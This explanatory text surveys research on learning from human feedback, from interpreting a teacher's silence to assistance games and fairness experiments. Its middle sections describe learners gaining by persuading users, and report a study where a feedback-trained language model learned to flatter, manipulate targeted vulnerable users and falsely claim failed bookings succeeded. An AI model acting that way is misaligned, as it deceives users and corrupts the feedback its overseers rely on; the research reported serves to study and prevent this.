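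A reward from the same teacher is nine times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. Three silences are therefore about as strong evidence for the action as two rewards, since 4.3³ and 9² are both close to 80. If the two silence rates were swapped, silence would be equally strong evidence against the action, and if they were equal, it would carry no information.

Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with other algorithms by asking university students and amateur dog trainers to teach an animated dog to chase rats from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog had to run up, down, left or right to meet it. The teachers could stop whenever they thought the dog had learned enough or would learn no more.

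In the first study, the dog had learned the correct response to all twelve positions by the end of 53% of sessions with SABL. The figure was 17% with an algorithm similar to TAMER, which ignored silence, and 19% with one similar to Cobot's, which counted silence as a reward of zero. SABL also needed significantly fewer actions to reach that point.

Across this study and a second one, Loftin and colleagues classified the teachers as follows:

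| Strategy | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 125 | 55% |
| Balanced | 93 | 41% |
| Punishment-focused | 6 | 3% |
| Inactive | 3 | 1% |

These figures are described as numbers of participants, but they total 227, and only 169 people took part in the two studies. They may count training sessions instead, since many people trained more than one dog. Either way, silence most often followed mistakes, and hardly anyone taught by punishment alone. Many people already use silence to mean something bad, which may be why telling the Pac-Man teachers that it would count that way did so little harm.

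### Learning the teacher's habits

A learner does not usually know its teacher's habits in advance, so I-SABL, the second algorithm, infers them while learning the task. Suppose the teacher has rewarded the dog for running left when a rat appears on the left. The dog now knows the right response to that rat, and can check how the teacher responded when it tried something else. If she said nothing, she is probably reward-focused, and her silence about other rats probably means that the dog was wrong there too.

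I-SABL does this for all the feedback at once. It starts by treating every combination of silence rates as equally likely, then alternates between working out which rates fit the feedback and which behaviour the teacher must have wanted given those rates.

In the second study, which recruited only from dog-training forums, the dog learned all twelve responses in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. I-SABL also needed significantly fewer actions to learn the whole task. It was no faster at first, which makes sense because it needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. SABL had reached 53% in the first study, so its success must depend a good deal on who is teaching, and only comparisons within the same study are reliable.

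Loftin and colleagues also used simulated teachers in a larger task, where the learner had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours the teacher wanted. With a reward-focused teacher, I-SABL needed 69 steps on average, while SABL needed 153 if it assumed the teacher was balanced. With a punishment-focused teacher, the figures were 76 and 191. That teacher was mostly silent as the learner improved, and I-SABL treated each silence as approval, so it needed only about 15 key presses from her. With a balanced teacher, there was almost no difference between the two algorithms.

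Misinterpreting a teacher's silence can be worse than ignoring it. When SABL treated a reward-focused teacher as punishment-focused, it counted silence after a mistake as approval. When it made the opposite error, it counted silence after a success as criticism. In both cases, it failed to learn the right behaviour in most runs.

SABL also treats all mistakes alike, although a real teacher may ignore a small one. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) uses a later version in which the chances of praise, criticism and silence depend on the action's advantage. Silence can then mean that an action was neither good nor bad enough to prompt a response.

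### Different teachers, same feedback

Different combinations of a teacher's habits and goal can produce the same feedback, which puts a basic limit on inferring the two together. Suppose a teacher is usually silent when a dog goes left and usually presses a key when it goes right. She may want it to go left and be punishing its mistakes, or she may want it to go right and be rewarding its successes. In the formulas for silence, swapping the right action with the wrong one and μ₊ with μ₋ leaves both probabilities of silence unchanged, so no amount of silence is enough to distinguish the two teachers.

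The learner can tell them apart by which key the teacher presses, provided it can assume that one key means praise and the other criticism. I-SABL can assume this because its designers fixed the error rate well below one half. If the learner also had to estimate the error rate, the key presses would not be enough in a task with two actions. A teacher who wants left and misjudges 10% of actions gives the same feedback, on average, as one who wants right and misjudges 90%.

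Ruling out the second teacher is reasonable, but other ambiguities are harder to dismiss. If a teacher says nothing when a robot takes a detour, she may not care how long the trip takes, or she may dislike the detour but comment only on success. A reward for an empty bowl may be a hint or an accidental click. Feedback from other situations helps resolve these ambiguities only if the teacher gives feedback the same way in all of them.

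I-SABL also assumes that a teacher's habits stay the same. Cobot's users stopped rewarding it once it did what they liked. If I-SABL had already classified such a user as reward-focused, it would treat the later silence as criticism and might stop doing what the user wanted. This problem was unlikely to appear in the dog experiments, because satisfied teachers could end the session.

### Thanks for trying

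Politeness can hide the meaning of spoken or written feedback, even though such feedback seems easier to interpret than a key press. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small language model that learned every night from the reactions of the simulated people it had served that day. In the main experiments, the model was a shopping assistant that handled 30 requests a day in WebShop, a mock online shop. A second model read the shopper's reaction to each attempt and decided whether the attempt had succeeded. At night, the assistant trained on the attempts that the second model had judged successful.

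When Kongsilp used the true outcome instead of the reader's opinion, the assistant's score on a separate set of shopping tasks rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When Kongsilp used the reader's opinion, with shoppers who reacted more or less as people do, two of the five runs reached 55 and 57 after two weeks. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

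The runs failed because the reader rated shoppers' politeness as approval. In one case, a shopper asked for a pair of loafers, the assistant bought nothing, and the shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reply the highest possible rating, with 92% confidence. In each of the three failed runs, the assistant learned from one to three such exchanges on the first night. As a result, it mostly stopped buying things, which led to more failures that shoppers could answer politely.

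So few mistakes could do so much damage because there was little other training data. The reader accepted at most six attempts on the first night of any run, so a single failure could make up most of the training. In experiments with three versions of the reader, seven of 20 runs included a failed attempt in the first night's training, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less.

Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if not. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it read as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since the new reader's guidelines included an example almost identical to the loafers reply. Four of five new runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up.

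The stricter reader also rejected more of the real approval, so the assistant got only about two lessons a day. By day 60, the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their lessons were correct. Kongsilp does not know why they fell. The results may be specific to very small models and to this shop, where the assistant learned little more than how to complete a purchase.

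Even a careful reader can be misled when the person giving thanks is mistaken. In another experiment, the model handled customer service for simulated airline passengers and shoppers, who could not see whether it had made the right changes in the company's database. They often sincerely thanked it for work it had done wrongly, and 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4%. When that model learned only from true successes, its score fell to 13%, but with three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

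## Incentives when feedback has its own channel and costs little

A teacher may also be silent simply because she doesn't think the next key press is worth the effort. Kermitbot's feedback keys have no effect on the maze, but pressing them still takes work.

### Three costs of teaching

The teacher has to make an effort to watch the learner, judge what it did and press the key. The teacher may also give up task reward in order to teach, as when a cook serves dinner late after slowing down so that an apprentice can follow. Teaching can harm the learner too, as when a shock hurts a dog or a scolding upsets a child.

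A separate channel removes only the loss of task reward. A remote-controlled shock collar is a separate channel because pressing its button does none of the dog's work, but it still hurts the dog and requires the owner's attention. The punishments that Sarin and colleagues studied are "costless" in a different sense, because they spare the person punished. With a simple program like Kermitbot, the main burden left is the teacher's effort.

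How much effort a teacher needs depends on how the learner uses her feedback. Ho and colleagues point out that punishing a learner out of positive circuits takes the teacher extra time and energy, which she doesn't need to spend if the learner treats her praise as information.

### When a key press is worth the effort

Suppose the teacher and the learner want the same thing. A simple rule is that she should send feedback when

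chance the learner is wrong × chance the feedback fixes it × loss per step × steps left > effort

The left side is the expected gain from the feedback, measured in the same units as the effort. Early in training, there might be a 50% chance that the robot has a bad habit and a 30% chance that a key press will fix it. If the robot loses 2 points per step because of the habit and 20 steps remain, the gain is 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 × 20 = 6. If pressing the key takes an effort of 1, the teacher should press it because the gain is larger than the effort.

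Late in training, the robot may have a 5% chance of being wrong, with five steps left. The gain is then 0.05 × 0.3 × 2 × 5 = 0.15, so the same key press is no longer worth making. Most of the drop in gain comes from the robot's improvement. If the robot were still 50% likely to be wrong, the gain with five steps left would be 1.5, and the key press would still be worth making.

When feedback takes no effort, even a gain of 0.15 is enough to justify it. The teacher should keep giving feedback as long as the learner might be wrong and has time to benefit. Any harm to the learner is added to the effort, so a scolding that takes an effort of 1 and does 3 points of harm is justified only if the gain is above 4.

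The rule can mislead a teacher who applies it to one key press at a time. Suppose a single press never changes the robot's choice, but three presses always do. The first press seems worthless, although all three together gain 0.5 × 1 × 2 × 20 = 20 for an effort of 3. The rule also assumes that feedback never makes the learner worse. If the software may credit a press to the wrong action, giving no feedback can be better even when pressing takes no effort.

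### A learner that pays to ask

Some learners can choose when to ask for feedback. With no penalty for asking, such a learner should always ask, since it could ignore any answer that did not help. The teacher would then have to judge every step, so researchers penalize the learner for each question to account for the teacher's time.

*Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) describes a robot that can make its owner tea or coffee each morning, or leave the choice to her. She gets 1 point for her favourite drink and 0 for the other, minus 0.1 if she makes the drink herself. If she knows which she likes, the robot should watch what she makes on the first day and make it for her from then on. Over 15 days, she gets 0.9 + 14 = 14.9 points, compared with 13.5 if the robot always leaves the choice to her. Without the 0.1 deduction, she would get 15 points either way, and the robot would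 have no reason to make a drink.

Asking helps less if the owner does not know the answer. If she has never tried either drink, her first choice is a guess, and a robot that copies it will be wrong half the time. Chan's robot does better by serving her a drink first, so that she finds out whether she likes it, and then letting her choose.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a general version of the problem. At each step, the learner chooses an action and decides whether to accept a fixed penalty to see the reward. The reward counts towards the learner's total even if the learner never sees it. If the penalty is zero, this becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

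In the simplest case, the learner chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown average rewards. Its best plan is to ask for feedback at first and then stop for good. If asking is not worthwhile now, it will not be at the next step either, because the learner will know no more and have less time to use the answer.

For tasks with several steps, Krueger and colleagues tried this formula for how many times to ask about each action:

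number of questions = k × episodes left × value of the answer per episode / price

Here k sets how readily the learner asks. With k = 1, 40 episodes left, an answer worth 0.5 per episode and a penalty of 2 for asking, the learner asks 10 times. The formula balances the same factors as the teacher's rule. It worked well in a task where most steps were unavoidable, because the learner did not waste questions on them, but in another task the learner asked too often.

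Ordinary learning methods can fail badly when asking a question carries a penalty. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, explain that a trial-and-error learner compares taking an action and asking with taking the same action without asking. Both earn the same reward, but asking incurs the penalty, so the agent learns never to ask. The answer helps only later, when the agent makes better choices.

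Schulze and Evans therefore built a planner that simulates how it would use the answers. On 25 small random problems, it earned an average of 60.2 points, compared with 55.7 for a simpler learner that asked about each action the first few times it tried it. But on their longest problem, the planner earned only 32.9 points to the simpler learner's 42.9, because it could not simulate enough possible futures.

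### Choosing whom to ask

Teachers can also differ in price and reliability. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that recommends conferences to a student. To learn which types of research paper are relevant to her, the program can ask one of three professors to compare two types. In the main experiment, the professors charge nothing, but each question takes up a day on which the program could have recommended a conference. So even when feedback has its own channel, asking for it can reduce task reward if the learner has to stop work to ask.

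A professor picks the more relevant type with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the difference in relevance and β is the professor's reliability. A nearly perfect professor picks the better type every time, whether the difference is 1 or 3. A professor with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time when the difference is 1 and 82% when it is 3, so the number of mistakes shows how large the difference is. Freedman and colleagues point out that a less reliable teacher can therefore sometimes be more informative.

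The effect requires the right amount of noise. The noisy professor in their experiment had a β of 0.01, which gives 50.2% and 50.7% for the same two differences. The program could not distinguish these percentages in 1,000 days.

Freedman and colleagues compared their program, which chose when and whom to ask, with programs that asked at random times during the first 50, 100 or 200 days and then stopped. Theirs earned the most reward and learned the relevance of each type most accurately. But the other programs could ask only the professor with a β of 0.01, which gave theirs an advantage. In a more direct test, their program was assigned a random professor for each question, and it then usually failed to find the best conference. When the professors charged more, the program asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference.

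In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were a $1.20 symptom survey, a $42 antigen test and a $62 PCR test. A program that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher than the active learner, but it never identified which vaccine worked best. The score covered only the trial. If it had also counted later patients, there would have been more steps left and the tests would have been worth more.

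### Why a learner might influence its teacher

A learner's actions can also change how the teacher rates it in future. For example, if a chatbot gives a plain answer today and another tomorrow, the user rates each one 5. If it instead spends today convincing her that she cannot manage without it, she rates that only 3, but tomorrow she rates an equally good answer 8.

With discount factor γ, the plain answer brings a total reward of 5 + 5γ and persuasion brings 3 + 8γ. Persuasion is better for the learner when γ is above 2/3, although the user gets nothing from it. In general, a learner that maximises future human reward has an incentive to influence the person giving it if this raises her later ratings enough to outweigh any immediate loss. It may even gain by misbehaving, if that gets it more attention.

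A myopic learner compares only 5 with 3, so it gives the plain answer. But it will also choose flattery or a convenient lie if that gets a higher rating immediately.

By contrast, a learner that treats feedback as evidence of what the user wants has an incentive to keep her ratings informative, for example by showing her what it has done. If it knows that she gives an 8 to anything after being persuaded, it can't learn what she wants from that 8, so it gains nothing by persuading her. This incentive exists only if the learner can tell why she is pleased, which Kongsilp's shopping assistant could not do. And if the designer tells the learner to satisfy whatever the user wants later, it may have a reason to change what she wants to something easier to satisfy.

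### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies that provide language models get thumbs-up ratings for free, since users do the rating. To see what training on such ratings might do, the researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

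At first, almost all of the model's behavior was acceptable, but within a few rounds of training it learned harmful ways to get good ratings. It encouraged bad decisions that users wanted to make and agreed with extreme political views. It also learned to claim success when a booking failed, because the user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it.

Some of this behavior required no planning. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the model replied only once, so it was giving the answer that got the best immediate rating. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks because users who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation. This is closer to influencing the teacher for future reward, although Williams and colleagues describe the setting as unrealistic.

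Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies and the rest gave sensible ratings, the model learned to recognise those few users from what it could read about them, and it treated the others normally. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. Adding safety examples to the training did not help much. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Since all the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how common it is for real people to reward harmful replies.

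Models can also learn flattery before they are trained on human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

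In one model, OLMo 3, the rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after preference training, during a stage that used problems with checkable answers. So a model that flatters users has not necessarily learned to do so from its raters. But these models learned from fixed sets of compared answers, while the model of Williams and colleagues kept getting new ratings for its latest behaviour, which gave it more chance to learn what pleased its users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also describes a mathematical result from the same year, which shows that training on a learned reward can amplify biases already in the preference data.

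### Raters who exaggerate

The teacher's rule was based on the assumption that she and the learner share a goal. When several people train one system and want different things, each may have a reason to exaggerate their feedback, and a separate channel lets them do so without interfering with the task.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give a small numerical example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In concrete terms, suppose Ann cares only about how brief a chatbot's replies are, and Ben only about how warm they are. Style A scores 1/2 on both. Style B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The system chooses the style with the highest total benefit.

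| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true benefit | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Ben's true benefit | 1/2 | 0 |
| **True total** | **1** | 3/4 |
| Benefit Ann claims | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total with Ann's claim** | 1/2 | **3/4** |

If Ann and Ben are both honest, the system chooses style A. But Ann can compare replies as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity. The system then chooses style B, which raises Ann's benefit from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers Ben's from 1/2 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method almost worthless to the group.

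A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting her preferences. The main result is that, without further assumptions about the problem, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters.

For example, ten raters might each have a different favourite, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. All ten have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to each of them, so its total benefit is nearly 10. But a theorem about voting implies that a strategyproof method must follow one person's wishes, limit the outcome to two fixed options, or choose at random between rules of these kinds. Following any one rater selects her favourite, which has a total benefit of only about 1, and two options fixed in advance may not include the shared second choice. This is a worst case, and an ordinary group might lose much less.

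Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median of the raters' estimated preferences instead of the average. If three people give a feature weights of 2, 3 and 10, the median is 3. If the third person claims 1,000 instead, the average rises from 5 to 335 but the median stays at 3. With the median, raters can gain little by lying when the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, and the most they can gain shrinks as each rater compares more answers.

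The median needs a lot of data. With d features, k raters and n comparisons from each, the bound on the loss grows roughly as

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Doubling the number of raters reduces the first term, but each rater must then make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, so the total number of comparisons increases eightfold.

The bound also assumes that the median approaches the average as more people take part, but this assumption fails when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +10, the median is −1 and the average is +3.4, however many raters there are. The system would then avoid a feature that benefits the group as a whole.

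Another approach is to ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that people gain nothing by exaggerating if the system takes a separate vote on each question and counts only which answer each person prefers. The same is true if the system picks one person at random and follows her preferences, because her report matters only if she is picked, and then she wants it to be accurate. The drawback is again that strong feelings count for no more than weak ones, so in a vote, three people who each gain 1 can defeat two who each lose 10.

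A system could keep using the strength of people's preferences but charge them for their influence. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from economics, which in its usual form charges each person for the loss her report causes the others. In the example, Ann's lie leaves Ben 1/2 worse off, so she would have to pay 1/2 to gain 1/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical.

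Payments can also discourage carelessness, which may be as much of a problem as lying when raters have no stake in the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that use payments to encourage honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check them against. In one, *output agreement*, raters earn more when their answers match, which gives them a reason to make an effort. However, a rater with an unusual opinion may earn more by guessing what the others will say.

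## Incentives when teaching is part of doing the task

Suppose the code editor Cursor offers a programmer a clumsy line that she could fix in two seconds. If she presses Tab, she saves time, but the software records a success. Rejecting the line teaches the software more accurately, but then she has to type the line herself. This is *entangled teaching*, in which the actions that teach the learner are also part of doing the task. Unlike a rater who gives feedback through a separate channel, this programmer makes more work for herself whenever she exaggerates her feedback.

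### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard model of entangled teaching, now usually called an *assistance game*. It builds on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what reward a person is pursuing from her actions, on the assumption that she is acting well.

A robot that learns by watching a person do a task can run into two problems. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is good and want some for itself, when it should want her to have it. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. She would teach more by showing the robot where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long, though neither is part of making one quick cup.

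In an assistance game, a person and a robot both act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ (theta), which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

The person and the robot share a reward, and neither gets a separate reward for teaching or learning. The person has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot earns more of the shared reward. For the same reason, she should stop teaching when a lesson would lose more reward than it gains.

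A person who ignored the robot would take whatever action earned the most immediate reward. Much earlier work assumed that people behave this way, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "demonstration by expert". They prove that this is not always the person's best policy, even when the robot expects her to follow it.

### Paperclips and staples

The proof uses a small game from the same paper, in which a person and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The machine sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples. Before she moves, the machine treats every value of θ as equally likely.

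The machine does best by acting on m, the average of the values of θ that fit what it has seen. Making 90 paperclips is then worth 90m, while making 50 of each is always worth 50, because a paperclip and a staple together are worth 1. So it should make only paperclips when m is above 50/90, or about 0.556, only staples when m is below about 0.444, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose the machine expects her to act as a lone expert, who would make two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. A lone expert would make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three choices are worth the same. If the machine sees two paperclips, it therefore infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

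Now let a paperclip be worth 0.52 and a staple 0.48.

| She makes | Worth | The machine makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | **51.00** |
| 2 staples | 0.96 | 90 staples | 43.20 | 44.16 |

An expert working alone would make two paperclips, because they are worth 1.04 to her and one of each item is worth only 1. But if she did this while teaching the machine, it would treat her slight preference as a strong one and make far too many paperclips. Making one of each instead loses her 0.04 but avoids a loss of 3.2.

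She should do this only while her preference is weak. Two paperclips lead to a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, and one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. She is indifferent when

92θ = 51, or θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554

Above that value she makes two paperclips. The same calculation for staples gives 41/92, or about 0.446, and between the two values she makes one of each.

The machine has no reason to respond differently once it knows that she is teaching. One of each now means that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and the average is still 0.5. Two paperclips mean that θ is above 0.554, with an average of about 0.78, so making 90 paperclips is still the best response. The arrangement is stable because neither she nor the machine can do better by changing only their own behavior.

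How much she will sacrifice depends on how much work remains. If the machine made nothing, she would switch at 0.5, like the lone expert. If it made only 9 of one kind or 5 of each, she would switch at 6/11, or about 0.545. As its output grows, her switch point approaches the machine's own threshold of 0.556.

She would not have to make this sacrifice if she could also press a button that meant "make 50 of each" without losing any reward. With θ at 0.52, she would make two paperclips, press the button, and get 1.04 + 50 = 51.04, which is 0.04 more than she gets by making one of each. The button would also help when teaching by example loses her more than it gains. At θ = 0.555, 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 49.95, but making one of each to show this would lose her 0.11. Without the button, she therefore makes two paperclips and accepts the 0.05 loss when the machine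 makes 90 more.

These gains are small on average. Only about 11% of the possible values of θ are in the range where she makes one of each. Averaged over all values, her teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3, and the free button would add less than 0.01 to that. The game proves that acting as a lone expert is not always best, though in this game it usually is.

### Showing and doing

The difference can be larger when the person has more to convey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. For the first half of the session, a simulated person steered while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started from a random place and chose its own moves.

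In one example, the lone expert drove straight to the best spot and stayed there. The robot learned where that spot was and little else, which is not much help if it later starts beside a different good area. The instructive teacher visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's picture of the whole map was much better. To choose her route, the program gave each possible path a score:

reward along the path − η × (mismatch)²

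The mismatch is how much the places on this path differ from the mix of places the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her preferences. The number η (eta) sets how much she cares about teaching, and when it is 0, she acts like an expert working alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, with either 3 or 10 features for the robot to learn about. The robot lost less reward through its mistakes after instructive demonstrations, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The teacher was a program that knew how the robot would learn, so the comparison shows what a good teacher could gain, but real people may not find demonstrations this instructive.

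The robot's expectations also affected how much the teacher could show it. If it expected her to move at random, it could learn nothing from her path. If it expected her to follow the best path perfectly, many different preferences led to the same path, and she could not show which was hers. The robot did best when it expected a good but imperfect driver, because she could then take an informative detour.

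A person can sometimes show a robot what she wants without getting a worse result, because the order in which she does the work can tell the robot her goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person and a robot who cook together. She wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but she can't tell the robot which. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. They earn 1 for making the right meal and 0 otherwise.

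If the person wants soup, she can start with a tomato. She needs tomatoes anyway, so showing the robot her goal doesn't slow her down. A robot that expects her to do this can also infer that she wants a sandwich when she starts with bread. Both meals contain bread, but she would have started with a tomato if she had wanted soup.

Finding such arrangements takes a lot of computation. One method is to imagine a coordinator who tells the robot what to do and gives the person a complete rule, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". With four options and ten possible meals, there are 4¹⁰ such rules, or about a million, for a single step. Malik and colleagues avoid this search. The person knows which meal she wants, so the software can use the robot's planned response to each of her actions to calculate her best action for each meal directly.

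This let them solve larger games than before. In the solutions, the person sometimes chose an otherwise worse action because it was a better signal to the robot, which then learned faster and earned more for her. Their method also works when the person usually, but not always, picks the better action, which is a more realistic model of the cook.

### Mistaking work for a lesson

The robot is only justified in inferring from the bread that the cook wants a sandwich if the cook is trying to teach it. A cook who wants soup and isn't thinking about the robot may cut the bread first because it is nearest.

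In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her goal, and *pedagogic* if she chooses her actions to teach a robot that assumes she is literal. A literal robot makes that assumption, while a pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching. Either robot can be wrong about her, and Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse.

Suppose a literal cook prepares her ingredients in random order. She starts with bread two-thirds of the time if she wants a sandwich and a quarter of the time if she wants soup. If the robot initially thought the two meals equally likely, seeing her start with bread should raise the probability of a sandwich to 73%. A literal robot can prepare the meat, which both meals need, and watch what she does next. A pedagogic robot is certain that she wants a sandwich, so it may go straight to the second slice of bread. That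 will be a mistake 27% of the time, when she wants soup, which takes only one slice.

The opposite mistake does less harm here. If the cook started with bread to signal a sandwich, a literal robot is less sure of the dish than it could be, but it can still prepare the meat and wait. Similarly, a literal machine in the paperclip game that sees one of each concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. If the teacher values a paperclip at 0.52, the machine is wrong about θ but still makes the 50 of each that she wanted.

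Milli and Dragan prove that the asymmetry is general: a pedagogic robot with a literal person does worse than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. The core of the argument is short and relies on the two sharing one reward:

1. A literal robot already makes the best possible use of a literal person's behaviour, so putting a pedagogic robot in its place cannot raise the reward.
2. A pedagogic person chooses her actions to get the most out of a literal robot, so putting her in the literal person's place cannot lower it.

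Literal reading is therefore the safer assumption for a designer who doesn't know how people will behave. But it may not be the best one when a person really is teaching, because a robot that correctly recognises a lesson may learn more from it, as the cooking robot did.

The proof also depends on a particular model of teaching, in which the person knows how the robot learns and works out the ideal lesson. Milli and Dragan then tested the effects of misreading on data from human teaching, and they point out that people's actual teaching differs from this model. Someone may try hard to teach and still not give the lesson that a pedagogic robot is designed for.

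### Learning each other's signals

The best pair of policies in the 2016 model assumes that the person and the robot could agree in advance on what their actions mean. If they work together many times, they can learn this instead. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for doing so over repeated rounds.

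In each round, the person sees her goal and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her goal, and responds. Both then see the reward. Her goal can change between rounds, so learning it once is not enough. But the pair can keep using a code, such as "when I start with bread, cut a second slice".

The assistant has more to learn from than the machine in the paperclip game, because it sees the reward after every round. The reward works rather like an honest rating sent through a separate channel. But it covers only the response the assistant gave, while the person knows what she wanted and can work out how well every other response would have done.

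The number of possible codes is enormous. With ten things she might want, ten actions for her and ten for the assistant, there are 10¹⁰ policies for each of them and 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

They set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Their algorithms keep this regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the best code would have earned 1,000 points over a very long series of rounds, the pair is guaranteed close to 632 and may well get more. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every such game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which is widely believed to be false.

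In the basic version, the regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the pair needs 16 times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall. If the two begin with a shared table that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, the regret grows roughly as √T, and they need only four times as many. She can then use a series of actions to tell the assistant how she would like it to behave.

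In these algorithms, the person plans for both herself and the assistant, follows her own half of the plan, and rarely changes it. The assistant does not know the plan and has to adapt quickly. Each time she changes her signals, part of what the assistant has learned goes out of date, so keeping slightly worse signals can be better than repeatedly improving them.

This advice is as much for the person as for the assistant's designer, and few people could follow it exactly, because her part of the method is an algorithm too. The guarantee also assumes that what she wants in each round is fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits on what the pair can learn if her wants may depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant's help changed her tastes.

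### Paying to teach fairness

All these models assume that a person will accept a worse result now in order to teach. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis used the ultimatum game to test whether people do this. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about this round's money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum.

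In the first experiment of *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), the researchers recruited 217 people online and analysed the choices of 213. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one, and received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session. In every round, this group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training.

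People in the training group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than those in the control group (p = 0.01). The groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6. Whether the offer came from an AI or a person made no clear difference.

These lessons cost participants little money. The researchers paid each person a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. Because the round was chosen from 24, the expected loss was less than a cent.

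In the second experiment, 127 people trained an AI that they would meet later, 107 trained one that only other participants would meet, and 101 were controls. The two training groups rejected unfair offers at about the same rate, and each rejected more than the controls did (p < 0.001 for both). They also rejected somewhat more fair offers than the controls, apparently because they were less likely to accept $4.

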